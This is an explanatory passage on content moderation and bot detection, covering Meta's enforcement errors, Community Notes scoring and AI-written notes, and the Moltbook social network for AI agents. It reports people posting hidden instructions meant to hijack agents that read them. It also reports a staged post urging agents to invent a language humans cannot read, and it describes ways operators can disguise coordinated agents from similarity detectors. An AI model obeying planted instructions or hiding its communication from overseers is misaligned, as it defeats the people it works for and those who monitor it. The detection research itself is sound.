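- A reviewer who spends one minute on each can handle 480 in an eight-hour day, so these appeals alone would occupy nearly 700 people every day.

The real rate may be well below the limit, but even at 0.01 percent there would be 30 million wrongful removals a quarter.

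The same mistakes look much worse by Meta's other measure, enforcement precision, which averaged around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. About one in eleven Facebook removals was therefore wrong. The two measures are compatible because Meta removes less than 1 percent of all content, so mistaken removals make up less than about 0.09 percent of it.

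Meta also tracks how much removed content people appeal and how much it restores. The amount restored is a poor measure of mistakes, though, because many people never appeal, and Meta sometimes restores content when circumstances change.

Automation can also make many mistakes at once, because faulty software repeats the same error wherever it runs. A careless reviewer, by comparison, might get a few hundred posts wrong in a day. In the fourth quarter of 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives.

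These precision figures cover content, and losing an account is usually far worse for its owner than losing a post. In the second half of 2025, the Oversight Board agreed to examine, for the first time, how Meta disables accounts.

### Meta's retreat in 2025

In January 2025 Meta decided that it had been removing too much content. It ended third-party fact-checking in the United States, and it stopped searching automatically for less serious violations, relying on user reports instead. Its stated aims were to allow more speech and make fewer mistakes. In August, Meta reported in *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by more than 75 percent.

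Social Media Today objected that a company that removes far less will make fewer mistakes. For example, if a platform cuts its removals from 1,000 to 250 and one in ten is still wrong, its mistakes fall from 100 to 25, a drop of 75 percent with no improvement in judgment. Judgment may also have improved, since precision on Instagram rose from just over 87 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to about 92 percent. But leaving doubtful cases alone would also raise precision, and it would lower recall.

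It is harder to tell whether the retreat did harm. Social Media Today pointed out that Meta was finding less bullying and harassment before users reported it, and argued that weaker enforcement means more harm. *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. Meta reports that the prevalence of rule-breaking content has stayed about the same in most areas. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because prevalence counts only what breaks the current rules, and Meta had loosened its rules on hateful speech. People could therefore see more abuse while measured prevalence stayed flat.

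### Making fake accounts more expensive

Filters can be useful without catching every fake account. Much of the abuse is done for profit, and a spammer who earns ten cents from an account before losing it will pay five cents for it but not twenty. The spammer cares about the price of a working account. If accounts cost five cents and nine in ten don't work on delivery, about the rate IntelEye reported for the ones it bought, each working account costs fifty cents.

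For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013) spent ten months buying Twitter accounts from 27 sellers in this market, typically for a few cents each. They used what they learned to build a classifier that recognized the sellers' other accounts. It found several million, and Twitter disabled 95 percent of them. In their active months, the 27 sellers had registered 10 to 20 percent of all the accounts that Twitter later flagged for spam. The researchers placed new orders right after the purge, and about 90 percent of the accounts they received were already suspended. The sellers began to recover within weeks, so the purge raised costs sharply but only briefly.

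Account prices can fall even under a phone number requirement, which ought to raise them more durably because numbers cost money. *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, 2014) examined 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts that the researchers bought and 300,000 that Google had disabled. Sellers had turned to free internet phone services and to short-lived numbers from India and Indonesia, which the researchers suspected came from people who verified accounts for a living. Prices for verified accounts fell by 30 to 40 percent, until Google penalized the phone carriers that sellers abused most.

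The requirement therefore costs an attacker only as much as the cheapest number the platform accepts, so the platform has to keep checking which number that is. Prices will have changed in the decade since, but the dormant accounts Meta found in Pakistan suggest that people still stockpile accounts.

### How Community Notes chooses what to show

Many misleading posts break no rule, so a platform has no grounds to remove them. In January 2021, Twitter, now X, began trying another approach, Community Notes, first called Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes that add context to a post, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if these ratings give it a high enough score.

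With simple voting, the larger political camp could push through any note it liked. The scoring method that Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe instead favors notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. It predicts the rating that user u gives note n, where 1 is helpful and 0 is not helpful:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful, and i_u is how lenient this user is. The factors f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the user and the note, and their product is positive when the two match. The note's score is i_n, the helpfulness that neither leniency nor shared viewpoint explains.

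Nobody tells the program who is on the left or the right. It finds all the values together by making this sum as small as possible over all the ratings:

(actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + 0.03 × (f_u² + f_n²)

The penalty on the i terms and μ is five times the penalty on the viewpoints, so the program explains as much as it can by viewpoint before it gives a note a high score.

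In an invented example, 90 of 100 raters have a viewpoint of −1 and the other ten have a viewpoint of +1. For every rater, μ and i_u add up to 0.4. The example omits the penalties for simplicity.

| Note | Ratings from the 90 | Ratings from the 10 | f_n | i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | All helpful | All not helpful | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Bridging | All helpful | All helpful | 0 | 0.6 |

For the partisan note, the model predicts 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 for the large camp and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 for the small one, which fits the ratings exactly. Both camps liked the other note, which viewpoint can't explain, so that note's score has to be high.

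In the 2022 version, Twitter displayed a note if its score was at least 0.40 and labeled it not helpful if its score was −0.08 or below. Notes in between needed more ratings. The partisan note would have stayed hidden even though 90 percent of raters found it helpful and the earlier rule required only 84 percent. The program also ran twice, dropping unreliable raters after the first run, including those who had agreed with the provisional verdicts less than 66 percent of the time. This and related filters removed about half of all raters.

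### Effective but late

Notes clearly reduce engagement once they appear. In Twitter's randomized test, people who saw notes were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or retweet the posts. *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) tracked 40,074 posts from spring 2023 and compared each post that received a note with a weighted average of posts that had spread in the same way but never got one. After a note appeared, reposts were 45.7 percent lower than they would otherwise have been.

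Over a post's whole life, however, the reduction in reposts was only 11.4 percent. The ratio of the two figures implies that about three quarters of the reposts came before the note. The reduction in views was 14 percent after the note appeared and 5.7 percent overall.

Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, measured the delay on about 238,000 posts. Displayed notes appeared a median of 18.1 hours after the post, while the average post received half of the reposts from its first 36 hours within about six hours. Only 10.1 percent of the notes volunteers wrote were ever displayed.

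In the published version of their study, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026) estimate that a displayed note reduces later reposts by 61.2 percent. This is higher than the other estimate mainly because it covers a longer period, and the effect grew over time. The two teams' results for the same months of 2023 are close, according to *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, the published version of Slaughter and colleagues' study.

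*Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that the first comment disputing a misleading post typically came after six minutes, compared with 9.7 hours for a Community Note. But those comments haven't passed any test of accuracy or broad appeal, and notes are slower because of that test.

### Notes written by AI

In September 2025 X began letting programs write notes, while people still did the rating. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran one of these programs for three months. X displayed 13 percent of the program's 1,614 notes, compared with 18 percent of the human notes on the same posts. This comparison was unfair to the AI because X released posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them. Most of the human notes were therefore written earlier and collected more ratings, and the algorithm gives lower scores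 to notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, 0.21 against 0.18. Individual ratings were also higher for the AI notes, with the largest difference among moderates.

AI writers then took over much of the work. Indicator reported in *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* that eight of them wrote 50.3 percent of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, and worried that a handful of operators had so much influence. The Community Notes team runs the largest writer. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that this writer produced 52 percent of the displayed notes that June. The number of displayed notes per day has risen by 86 percent since AI writers arrived. Among posts with a displayed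 note, 42 percent had attracted no human note, so much of the AI writers' work adds coverage.

X limits how many notes each AI writer can submit a day, based on the share of its notes rated helpful minus the share rated not helpful. A score of 10 percent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 percent allows 500. The average human writer would score about 1.4 percent.

Writing notes now takes little effort, but rating them still takes people. Of the notes awaiting a verdict, 54 percent had fewer than the ten ratings effectively needed for display. The shortage shows most in collaborative notes, which an AI drafts and then revises in response to volunteers' suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, found that revision improved these notes, yet only 1.8 percent reached helpful status, compared with 14.1 percent of AI-written and 9.0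 percent of human-written notes. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions.

With so few raters, a small organized group can have a large effect. In the simulations of *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), coordinated raters could completely suppress the helpful notes they targeted while leaving other notes almost untouched. Between 5 and 20 percent of raters were enough to defeat the algorithm, depending on how polarized the rest were.

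Something similar may already happen on X. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote down a note that had reached helpful status. The note lost that status after about a day. The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused it, but the reporters found at least 20 other such appeals by this channel and another. Wojcik and colleagues made the algorithm strict because they considered showing a bad note worse than hiding a good one, but that strictness also makes good notes easier to suppress.

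## What happened on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents?

The detectors, takedowns and filters described so far were used on networks of mostly human users. Moltbook let researchers try some of the same methods on a network where nearly every account belongs to an AI agent. Like Reddit, the site has topical communities, called submolts, and a karma score that is supposed to reflect the votes an agent receives. People can read everything, but the site has no button for them to post.

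### How agents join and post

Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to its owner's messaging apps and other tools. Simon Willison, a software developer, reproduced the joining instructions on his weblog, and Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, describe what happens afterwards:

1. The owner sends the agent one line, telling it to read a file called skill.md on Moltbook's website and follow the instructions.
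2. The agent signs itself up and sends its owner a link for claiming it.
3. The owner posts on X to prove ownership.
4. The agent adds Moltbook to its heartbeat, a list of chores that OpenClaw runs on a schedule, by default every 30 minutes.
5. At each check, the agent downloads a second file, heartbeat.md, and works through it. It looks at the feed, perhaps comments on something, perhaps writes a post, and stops until the next check.

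Since all the agents download the same checklist, Moltbook can change how they behave by editing one file. Zerhoudi and colleagues identified six such edits from archived copies of the file. Rate limits and content filters changed behavior immediately. Advice, such as a suggestion to upvote good posts, had no effect until it became a step on the checklist.

*When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write other files to set their agents' beliefs, personality and posting rules, and that some owners probably leave much more to the agent than others do.

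### Growth and decline

The earliest available post dates from January 28, 2026. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that within three days more than 150,000 agents had registered and the site was receiving almost 43,000 posts a day. The posts that made headlines were about machine consciousness, the obsolescence of humanity, and a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism.

Comments peaked between February 4 and 6, at 2.2 million in one day. A week later, posts peaked at 148,897 in a day while comments fell below 10,000, and after March 1 the number of posts halved. Zerhoudi and colleagues trace all three shifts to changes in Moltbook's instructions, so the totals are a poor measure of the agents' or their owners' interest. Most agents didn't stay long. Of the 53,809 agents that had posted or commented at least five times, 92.7 percent had been inactive for more than two days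 when the data ended on March 9.

Meta announced the next day that it was buying the site. It didn't disclose the price, and the site's founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, joined its AI research division (Cyprus Mail's *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook* (2026)). Meta said the deal "opens up new ways for AI agents to work for people and businesses" (quoted in Sobhan's *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents* (2026)).

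Moltbook was still running in October. De Marzo and colleagues had collected 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by October 6. Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026), in *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, followed the site until July 31 and found that comments had levelled off while posts kept declining. They counted 183,565 active accounts, slightly fewer than the roughly 185,000 De Marzo and colleagues had found by October. The teams collected their data separately, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but few new agents seem to have arrived in between.

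### People posing as agents

People could pose as agents on Moltbook, the reverse of the problem with bots on Twitter, and at first this was easy. 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* reported that the site had left its database open, which let anyone take over any agent and post as it. Gal Nagli of the security company Wiz, who could also edit existing posts, told reporters that there was no way to verify whether an agent or a person had written a post (Fortune, 2026). According to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, people had staged one of the most famous posts, in which an agent seemed to be urging others to invent a secret language that humans couldn't read. *When Agents Talk* also found people bypassing the site's verification of agents to run spam campaigns and to post hidden instructions meant to hijack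 any agent that read them.

The database also showed that only about 17,000 human accounts had registered the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed, an average of 88 each. Moltbook didn't limit registrations, so one person could add thousands of agents with a simple loop.

Most of those 1.5 million agents never did anything visible, and ownership looks different among the ones that did. Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *MoltGraph*, found 9,019 X accounts behind a sample of 11,874 agents. One account, which they identify as belonging to Moltbook's creator, had 2,328 agents, and no other account had more than four. But X accounts are also easy to create, and Li found that 31 percent of the owners' accounts had no followers, so some owners may have used several accounts.

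The record of owners may also be unreliable. In MoltGraph, the ten agents whose posts attracted the most discussion all have the account of Moltbook's creator listed as their owner. Mukherjee and colleagues say he made agents for maintenance and testing. Those are unlikely to include all ten, so his account may sometimes be a placeholder.

Owners can control what their agents post by telling them what to write, without breaking into a database. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* suggests that instructions range from "Post about whatever you want" to a finished text for the agent to copy, and notes that too many comments appeared too quickly for people to have written them all. Calling an agent autonomous can therefore mean that nobody told it to post at that moment or that nobody told it what to say, and an agent might be autonomous in only one of these senses.

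### Li's timing method

Li tried to detect the first kind of human involvement from the gaps between an agent's posts. An agent left alone runs on a schedule, so its posts should be evenly spaced, but posts its owner tells it to make will come at irregular times.

The measure is the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap.

If an agent's gaps between posts are 4.0, 4.2, 3.9 and 4.1 hours, the average is 4.05 hours, and the gaps differ from it by −0.05, 0.15, −0.15 and 0.05. The squares of these differences average 0.0125, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, about 0.11. Dividing 0.11 by 4.05 gives a coefficient of about 0.03. Another agent has gaps of 0.2, 1, 2 and 20 hours. Its average gap is 5.8 hours and its standard deviation is 8.2, so its coefficient is about 1.4. Dividing by the average makes different schedules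 comparable, so an agent that posts every hour and one that posts every 12 hours can both have coefficients close to zero.

Li collected 226,938 posts from the site's first two weeks and scored the 9,838 agents that had posted at least five times, ignoring gaps of less than a second.

| Coefficient of variation | Li's interpretation | Share of scored agents |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
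| 0.5 to 1 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

The other 82 percent of agents had posted too rarely to be scored.

Li then looked for the first post on each of six themes that had gone viral. None came from an agent the method classified as autonomous. The first posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from irregular agents. The first anti-human post came from an agent in the unclear range, but Li attributed this theme to people as well, because it became seven times rarer after an outage in early February. Another theme, the phrase "my human", was in Moltbook's instructions. The evidence on the sixth, secret languages, was mixed.

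This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Only four of the six first posters had a usable timing score, and if 15.3 percent of agents are autonomous, four random agents will include no autonomous ones about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). The first post to use a keyword also isn't necessarily the one that made the theme popular, especially for consciousness, whose keywords include common words like "awareness" and "existence". The "my human" theme fell by almost three quarters after the outage even though Li doesn't attribute it to people, so a steep decline isn't a reliable sign of human prompting.

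### Does irregular posting mean that a person is involved?

Li had no agents whose level of human influence was known, so Li checked the timing scores against two other signals. One was content, such as promotional language or signs that the agent was completing an assigned task, and the other was the owner's X account. Neither was significantly associated with timing. Cramer's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.04 in both cases. Li concludes that the three signals measure different aspects of human influence. That's possible, but we would also expect these results if timing didn't measure human influence at all.

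The main validation therefore came from the outage. Moltbook went offline after the security breach and reset agents' login credentials. In the first six hours after it came back, 87.7 percent of the agents that posted were irregular, compared with 36.9 percent overall. Li reasons that owners who prompted their agents by hand noticed the restart and returned first.

However, the outage can make a regular agent look irregular, because Li removed very short gaps but not long ones. An agent with nine gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours, Li's figure for the length of the outage, has an average gap of eight hours and a standard deviation of 12. Its coefficient is therefore 1.5, well into the human-influenced range. Even if it had posted every four hours for the entire two weeks apart from the outage, it would have scored just over 1. Agents that posted soon after the restart were probably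 more likely than others to have been active before the outage, and so to have the long gap in their records. This may largely explain the 87.7 percent.

The outage can't explain all the irregularity, because about two thirds of the agents in Li's data first posted after February 5, when it was already over. But it may have distorted the totals considerably. When Li repeated the analysis on short windows after the restart, 39 to 48 percent of agents were classified as autonomous. Longer observation also lowers the figure, because an agent that seems regular for three days may not stay regular for two weeks.

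The outage has other problems as a test. Li also writes that scheduled agents came back before human-operated ones, which is the opposite of the main argument, and counts both patterns as support. The exact times in the methods section make the outage about 68 hours long instead of 44. Li's data contain some comments from February 2, when the site was supposedly down, and Zerhoudi and colleagues report a spike in activity around February 1 and 2. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks with a lot of AI assistance and warns that errors may remain.

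A more basic difficulty is that agents can post at irregular times for many reasons without a person's involvement. *Autoreflection* (2026), a study of three early Moltbook agents, notes that an agent's timing may be irregular because another agent mentions it, an outside event triggers it, it hits a usage limit and retries, or someone closes the laptop it runs on. An agent can also wake up on schedule and decide not to post.

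That last possibility is enough to make the method fail. If an agent wakes on a regular schedule and posts with probability p each time, its coefficient of variation will tend toward √(1 − p). An agent that posts at half of its wake-ups will score about 0.71, which falls in the unclear range. An agent would have to post at least three times out of four to be classified as autonomous.

Agents do not all follow the same schedule. Li describes a cycle of four hours or more, whereas Zerhoudi and colleagues describe one of 30 minutes. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reports running its own Moltbook agents every 20 minutes. When the server ran short of resources or an agent hit a limit, the researchers restarted the session by hand, sometimes at a different frequency. This disturbed the agents' timing but did not tell them what to post.

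Zerhoudi and colleagues applied the same coefficient of variation to the 100 most active agents that were still posting in March. By their threshold of 0.7, 99 of them were irregular, yet they were obviously automated. The busiest had acted 58,995 times, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. The agents worked in rapid bursts separated by long pauses, which makes the coefficient high. Zerhoudi and colleagues' method differed from Li's, which excluded comments and gaps of under a second, but the result still shows that agents can act irregularly without human control.

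Regular timing is better evidence, because no person is likely to post on the minute, day and night, for a week. A very regular account is almost certainly automated, though its owner may have written every word in advance. Li argues that regular timing is hard to fake because keeping it up takes sustained effort, but a person who wanted to look like an autonomous agent could use an ordinary scheduling program. The 15.3 percent is roughly the share of agents that kept to a schedule, and the 54.8 percent can't be read as the share that people were directing.

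### Four accounts with a third of the comments

Timing worked much better when Li compared accounts with one another. Four accounts, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone, wrote 131,399 of the 405,707 comments in the first part of the data, or 32.4 percent, nearly all of them on February 5. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. The accounts mostly chose new posts with few upvotes, where an early comment would be easy to see.

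Their share of all comments on the site may have been lower. Moltbook's own counters showed 3.86 million comments over the two weeks, and the number of comments Li had the text of was only 11.6 percent of that count.

A search for copied text might not have caught the four accounts. Their comments were more varied than those of ordinary agents, and one account's comments were no more similar to each other than to those of the other three. Li says in one passage that a single person controlled all four and in another that there may have been several operators. Either way, the repeated 12-second gaps on hundreds of posts are strong evidence of a common script. The timing resembles that of the Rome bots, which all retweeted their candidate within minutes.

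After February 5, the share of these accounts fell from 32.1 to 0.5 percent. In the summary, Li credits action by the platform but doesn't describe it, and in the main text Li says only that the accounts stopped. Other accounts soon took their place, including ClaudeOpenBot, which posted 8,337 comments in about ten hours.

Flooding remained common. De Marzo and colleagues looked for posts where most comments were duplicates or a few accounts had written nearly all of them. They found 33,578 such posts, less than 1 percent of the total, but these held about 10 million comments, roughly half of all the comments they had collected by October. Studies of agents' social behavior that include this material will largely be measuring spam scripts.

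### Coordination episodes in MoltGraph

MoltGraph, a public dataset for studying coordination among agents, contains 57,465 posts and 101,500 comments from January 28 to February 26. This is a small part of the site, since Li collected almost four times as many posts from a two-week period.

Mukherjee and colleagues look for bursts of activity around a single post or comment, rather than building a similarity network from everything two accounts have in common. They count a coordination episode when at least five different agents comment on or upvote the same item within ten minutes, and they merge overlapping bursts. This gave 5,479 episodes around posts, with an average of nearly nine agents and a duration of about four minutes. Of these, 98.33 percent lasted less than a day. Searching for ten-minute bursts naturally turns up short episodes, so this figure is weak evidence of how long groups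 of agents work together.

The rule also doesn't account for how often this would happen by chance. Suppose 2,000 unconnected agents each check a feed every 30 minutes, starting at random times. About 667 of them will see a new post at the top in its first ten minutes. If each has a 1 percent chance of commenting, the post will get 6.7 comments on average in that time, and has about a four in five chance of getting at least five. The rule would then count it as coordinated, even though the agents acted independently. These numbers are invented, but real agents do react this fast. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that, on posts that received comments, the first came after a median of 55 seconds.

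Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether coordinated posts got more attention. They compared each one with posts from the same submolt at about the same time. They measured early engagement by counting comments and upvotes in the first five days, and exposure by recording about twice a day which posts appeared in the site's feeds.

| Comparison | Early engagement | Exposure in feeds |
|---|---|---|
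| All coordinated posts | 506% higher | 243% higher |
| Without accounts linked to the platform | 365% higher | 105% higher |

These differences are large even after excluding the accounts linked to the platform. Mukherjee and colleagues also tried five other combinations of group size and time window. Coordinated posts did better in all five, though the standard rule produced the highest figures of the six.

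None of this shows that coordination caused the extra attention. A post counts as coordinated only if at least five agents engage with it early, and those five also count toward its early engagement. If the comparison posts averaged two comments and upvotes combined, the coordinated posts would be at least 150 percent ahead by definition. A post by a well-known agent may also both attract a quick burst of engagement and stay in the feeds longer. Matching posts by submolt and time doesn't remove that advantage, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the author's karma best predicted whether a post got any response.

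The labels are also weak, because they rely on Moltbook's own spam flags, which can be late or wrong, and nobody checked them by hand. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge this and call their results associations. They recommend treating a coordination episode as a reason to look more closely, since ordinary community activity can look the same.

An experiment could establish the cause. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite one by Muchnik and colleagues on a site used by people, where giving randomly chosen items a single upvote made further upvotes 32 percent more likely. In a similar trial on Moltbook, agents would promote randomly chosen posts, and researchers would compare those posts with the rest.

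### Do agents behave like people in groups?

Agents on Moltbook behave like human users in some respects. De Marzo and colleagues found that a few agents and posts get most of the activity, as on human sites, and that attention to a post fades in a similar way. But these patterns are also common in markets and biological networks, so finding them on Moltbook doesn't show that the agents socialize much. Some of these patterns also changed after the first weeks.

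On Moltbook, a discussion ten times as large gets only about six times as many upvotes, compared with about ten times as many on Reddit. Moltbook's upvotes grow with the size of the discussion raised to the power of 0.78. Zerhoudi and colleagues point out that commenting was part of the agents' checklist while upvoting originally wasn't. That would explain why votes are scarce in general. But De Marzo and colleagues note that a uniform reluctance to vote would lower the count by the same proportion in small and large discussions, leaving the ratio at ten. They tested four other explanations, including hidden downvotes and the author's standing, and rejected them all.

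The clearest difference is that agents rarely answer one another. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared their measurements with published figures for people:

| Measure | Moltbook | Sites for people |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions that the other party returned | 3.3% | 30–60% in online communities |
| Discussions in which the original poster commented | 8.6% | 30–40% on Reddit |
| Downvotes as a share of votes | 0.6% | 10–20% on Reddit |

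In 85.6 percent of the discussions on Moltbook, no comment got a reply. Li found even less reciprocity, 1.1 percent, partly because Li had only a fraction of the comments. An exchange looks one-sided if the sample includes one agent's comment but not the other's answer. Zerhoudi and colleagues also missed some nested replies, so real threads were probably somewhat deeper than these figures suggest. The figures for people come from various earlier studies with their own definitions. Still, these problems seem too small to explain a tenfold difference.

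Di Ciocco and colleagues compared Moltbook and Reddit more directly, using the same measures for both. They chose Reddit data from January to July 2008, just after Reddit began letting users create their own communities. Moltbook had more cases of one agent commenting on two others that never responded, while Reddit had more mutual exchanges and chains of conversation. Submolts were also less distinct from one another than Reddit's communities, and their content drifted further from their names over time. Reddit was growing during those months and Moltbook was shrinking, which may have contributed to the differences.

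Li cites an early study by Lin and colleagues, which found that about a third of all messages on Moltbook were copies of viral templates. This much repetition would have been a strong reason to suspect a botnet on Twitter. Some of the repetition on Moltbook was spam, but unconnected agents may also produce similar text because they run on similar models and follow the same instructions.

One exception in MoltGraph was a pair of agents, moltalphahk and ahmiao, that replied to each other a total of 260 times across more than 100 posts. Such a pair might be friends in some loose sense, they might be stuck in a loop, or one owner might be trying to make both look popular. Their public posts may not be enough to tell which.

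Any of these habits could change if the agents' instructions changed. The checklist in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* began by telling each agent to check its notifications and reply to comments on its own posts. Agents with that instruction would presumably return to their own threads far more often than most agents on Moltbook did. A detector that had learned normal behavior before such a change could mistake thousands of newly talkative agents for a coordinated campaign.

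## Which detection signals still work when nearly everyone is an AI agent?

A detection signal is useful if it is common among the accounts an overseer wants to find and rare among the rest. Retweeting a candidate together within minutes exposed the Rome bots because ordinary users seldom did this. On an agent network, the ordinary users are agents too, so behavior that is rare among humans may be common there.

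### Looking for harmful agents instead of bots

Signs of automation no longer help identify harmful accounts. If agents run all 10,000 accounts on a forum and 50 of those accounts are harmful, a perfect bot detector flags every account. Its precision in finding harmful ones is 0.5 percent, the same as picking accounts at random.

The overseer therefore has to look for harmful agents directly. A detector with a recall of 95 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent would correctly flag about 48 of the 50 harmful agents and wrongly flag about 498 of the other 9,950. Its precision would be just under 9 percent. An investigator using it would still read only about 11 accounts for each harmful one, instead of 200. But an overseer who suspended every flagged account would suspend about ten harmless agents for every harmful one. For half of its flags to be correct at the same recall, the detector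 would need a false positive rate of about 0.5 percent.

Even 5 percent may be hard to reach, because a harmful agent probably differs less from a harmless agent than a crude bot does from a person. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that comparing bots with randomly chosen users inflates detectors' scores, and recommends comparing bots with users who post just as often but show no signs of coordination. In an agent network, the comparison group would be harmless agents that are as active as the harmful ones and run on the same model.

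### The fox8 botnet and writing style

An early botnet that ran on a language model was discovered because its operator was careless. ChatGPT used to refuse some requests with a stock sentence containing the words "as an AI language model", and the bots sometimes tweeted the refusal. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for this phrase and found 9,112 accounts that had used it. They checked 100 by hand, and 76 probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's output. Some of the others kept linking to the same three websites, including fox8.news. In all, 1,140 accounts linked to at least one of the three, and the researchers named them the fox8 botnet.

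Botometer missed nearly all of the bots. Its developers had trained it before ChatGPT came out, and each bot looked ordinary on its own. Most of the accounts were more than seven years old. They posted stolen selfies and mixed original tweets with replies and retweets.

Detectors of AI-written text did little better. GPTZero, a commercial detector, put the probability of AI authorship near zero even for the refusals. OpenAI's detector showed some promise on single tweets, so Yang and Menczer averaged its scores for each account and chose the threshold that best separated the 1,140 bots from 1,140 human accounts. That threshold had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.84, but it also flagged 815 of 1,986 random Twitter accounts, or 41 percent.

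The researchers believed such bots were still rare, so they looked through the 250 accounts with the highest scores. Only a few seemed suspicious. Many had posted just one or two very short tweets, and "thank you" and "amen" each scored above 60, over the threshold of 52.7.

These text detectors are more than three years old, but even a perfect one wouldn't solve the problem on a network where agents write everything, because it would flag every post. Identifying which model wrote a post might help, but harmful and harmless agents can use the same model.

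Later work mostly confirms that text is a weak signal. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) reports that existing detectors lose accuracy on bots driven by language models, because these bots write much like people and adapt to whoever they are talking to. *Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) suggests relying on an account's history instead. On 2,432 old Twitter accounts, a classifier that used features such as account age and follower counts had an AUROC of 0.977, against 0.830 for one that used text. Katyal then rewrote the bots' tweets to contain about as many links, hashtags and mentions as people's tweets. The text classifier's score fell from 0.842 to 0.785, while the history classifier's stayed about the same.

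The last result is less impressive than it sounds, because rewriting a tweet doesn't change any of the features in the history classifier. A simple program, not a language model, did the rewriting. The bot accounts in this dataset were also younger than the human accounts, averaging 1,429 days against 2,420, whereas most of the fox8 accounts were old. Account age is even less useful to an overseer on a network like Moltbook, where every account dates from January 2026 or later.

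### Unrelated agents on the same model behave alike

Similarity methods link accounts that share unusually many pages, images or phrases. They assume that unrelated accounts seldom make the same choices. Agent networks cause the most trouble for these methods, because thousands of unrelated owners may use the same model, and their agents may therefore make the same choices.

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured how often two copies of a model make the same choice. They asked 16 models and a group of people to name things like a letter or a city. Some participants earned a reward for matching a partner they couldn't talk to, some for differing from the partner, and some for any valid answer.

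| Reward | Copies of the same model agreed | People agreed |
|---|---|---|
| For matching | 72% | 31% |
| For differing | 27% | 3.5% |

When the reward didn't depend on the partner, every model still agreed with its own copies substantially more often than people agreed with one another. Pairs of different models also agreed more often than people did, but by a smaller margin.

The 27 percent could help a detector, since an operator who tells a hundred agents to act like strangers may not fully succeed. However, the models differed more when the researchers told them to write a long list of answers and pick one at random. An operator who wants to hide a group of agents can use tricks like this. Innocent owners have no reason to, so their agents might end up looking more alike than the agents in the hidden group.

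A small increase in ordinary similarity can have a very large effect on a detector. Suppose two unrelated agents have 50 chances to coincide, such as 50 occasions on which each picks a post to comment on, and the detector flags any pair that coincides at least five times. If the chance is p each time and the occasions are independent, the share of unrelated pairs flagged is

1 − the sum, for k from 0 to 4, of C(50, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁰⁻ᵏ,

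where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k occasions out of 50.

| Chance of coinciding each time | Average coincidences | Unrelated pairs flagged | Pairs flagged among 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 0.3% | about 1,600 |
| 10% | 5 | 57% | about 284,000 |

At 10 percent, the typical unrelated pair exceeds the threshold. The numbers are invented, but they show why we can't simply reuse a threshold that worked on people in a network of agents.

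### A test on Telegram

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested detectors on both kinds of background. They collected about a million messages from 195 public Telegram channels (feeds that broadcast to subscribers), chosen for their coverage of the Israel-Gaza and Israel-Iran conflicts. They then had a language model write fictional campaigns for groups of 5 to 20 fake channels and inserted these into the real data. Each fake channel posted mostly ordinary news commentary. Because the researchers had created the campaigns, they knew which channels belonged to them.

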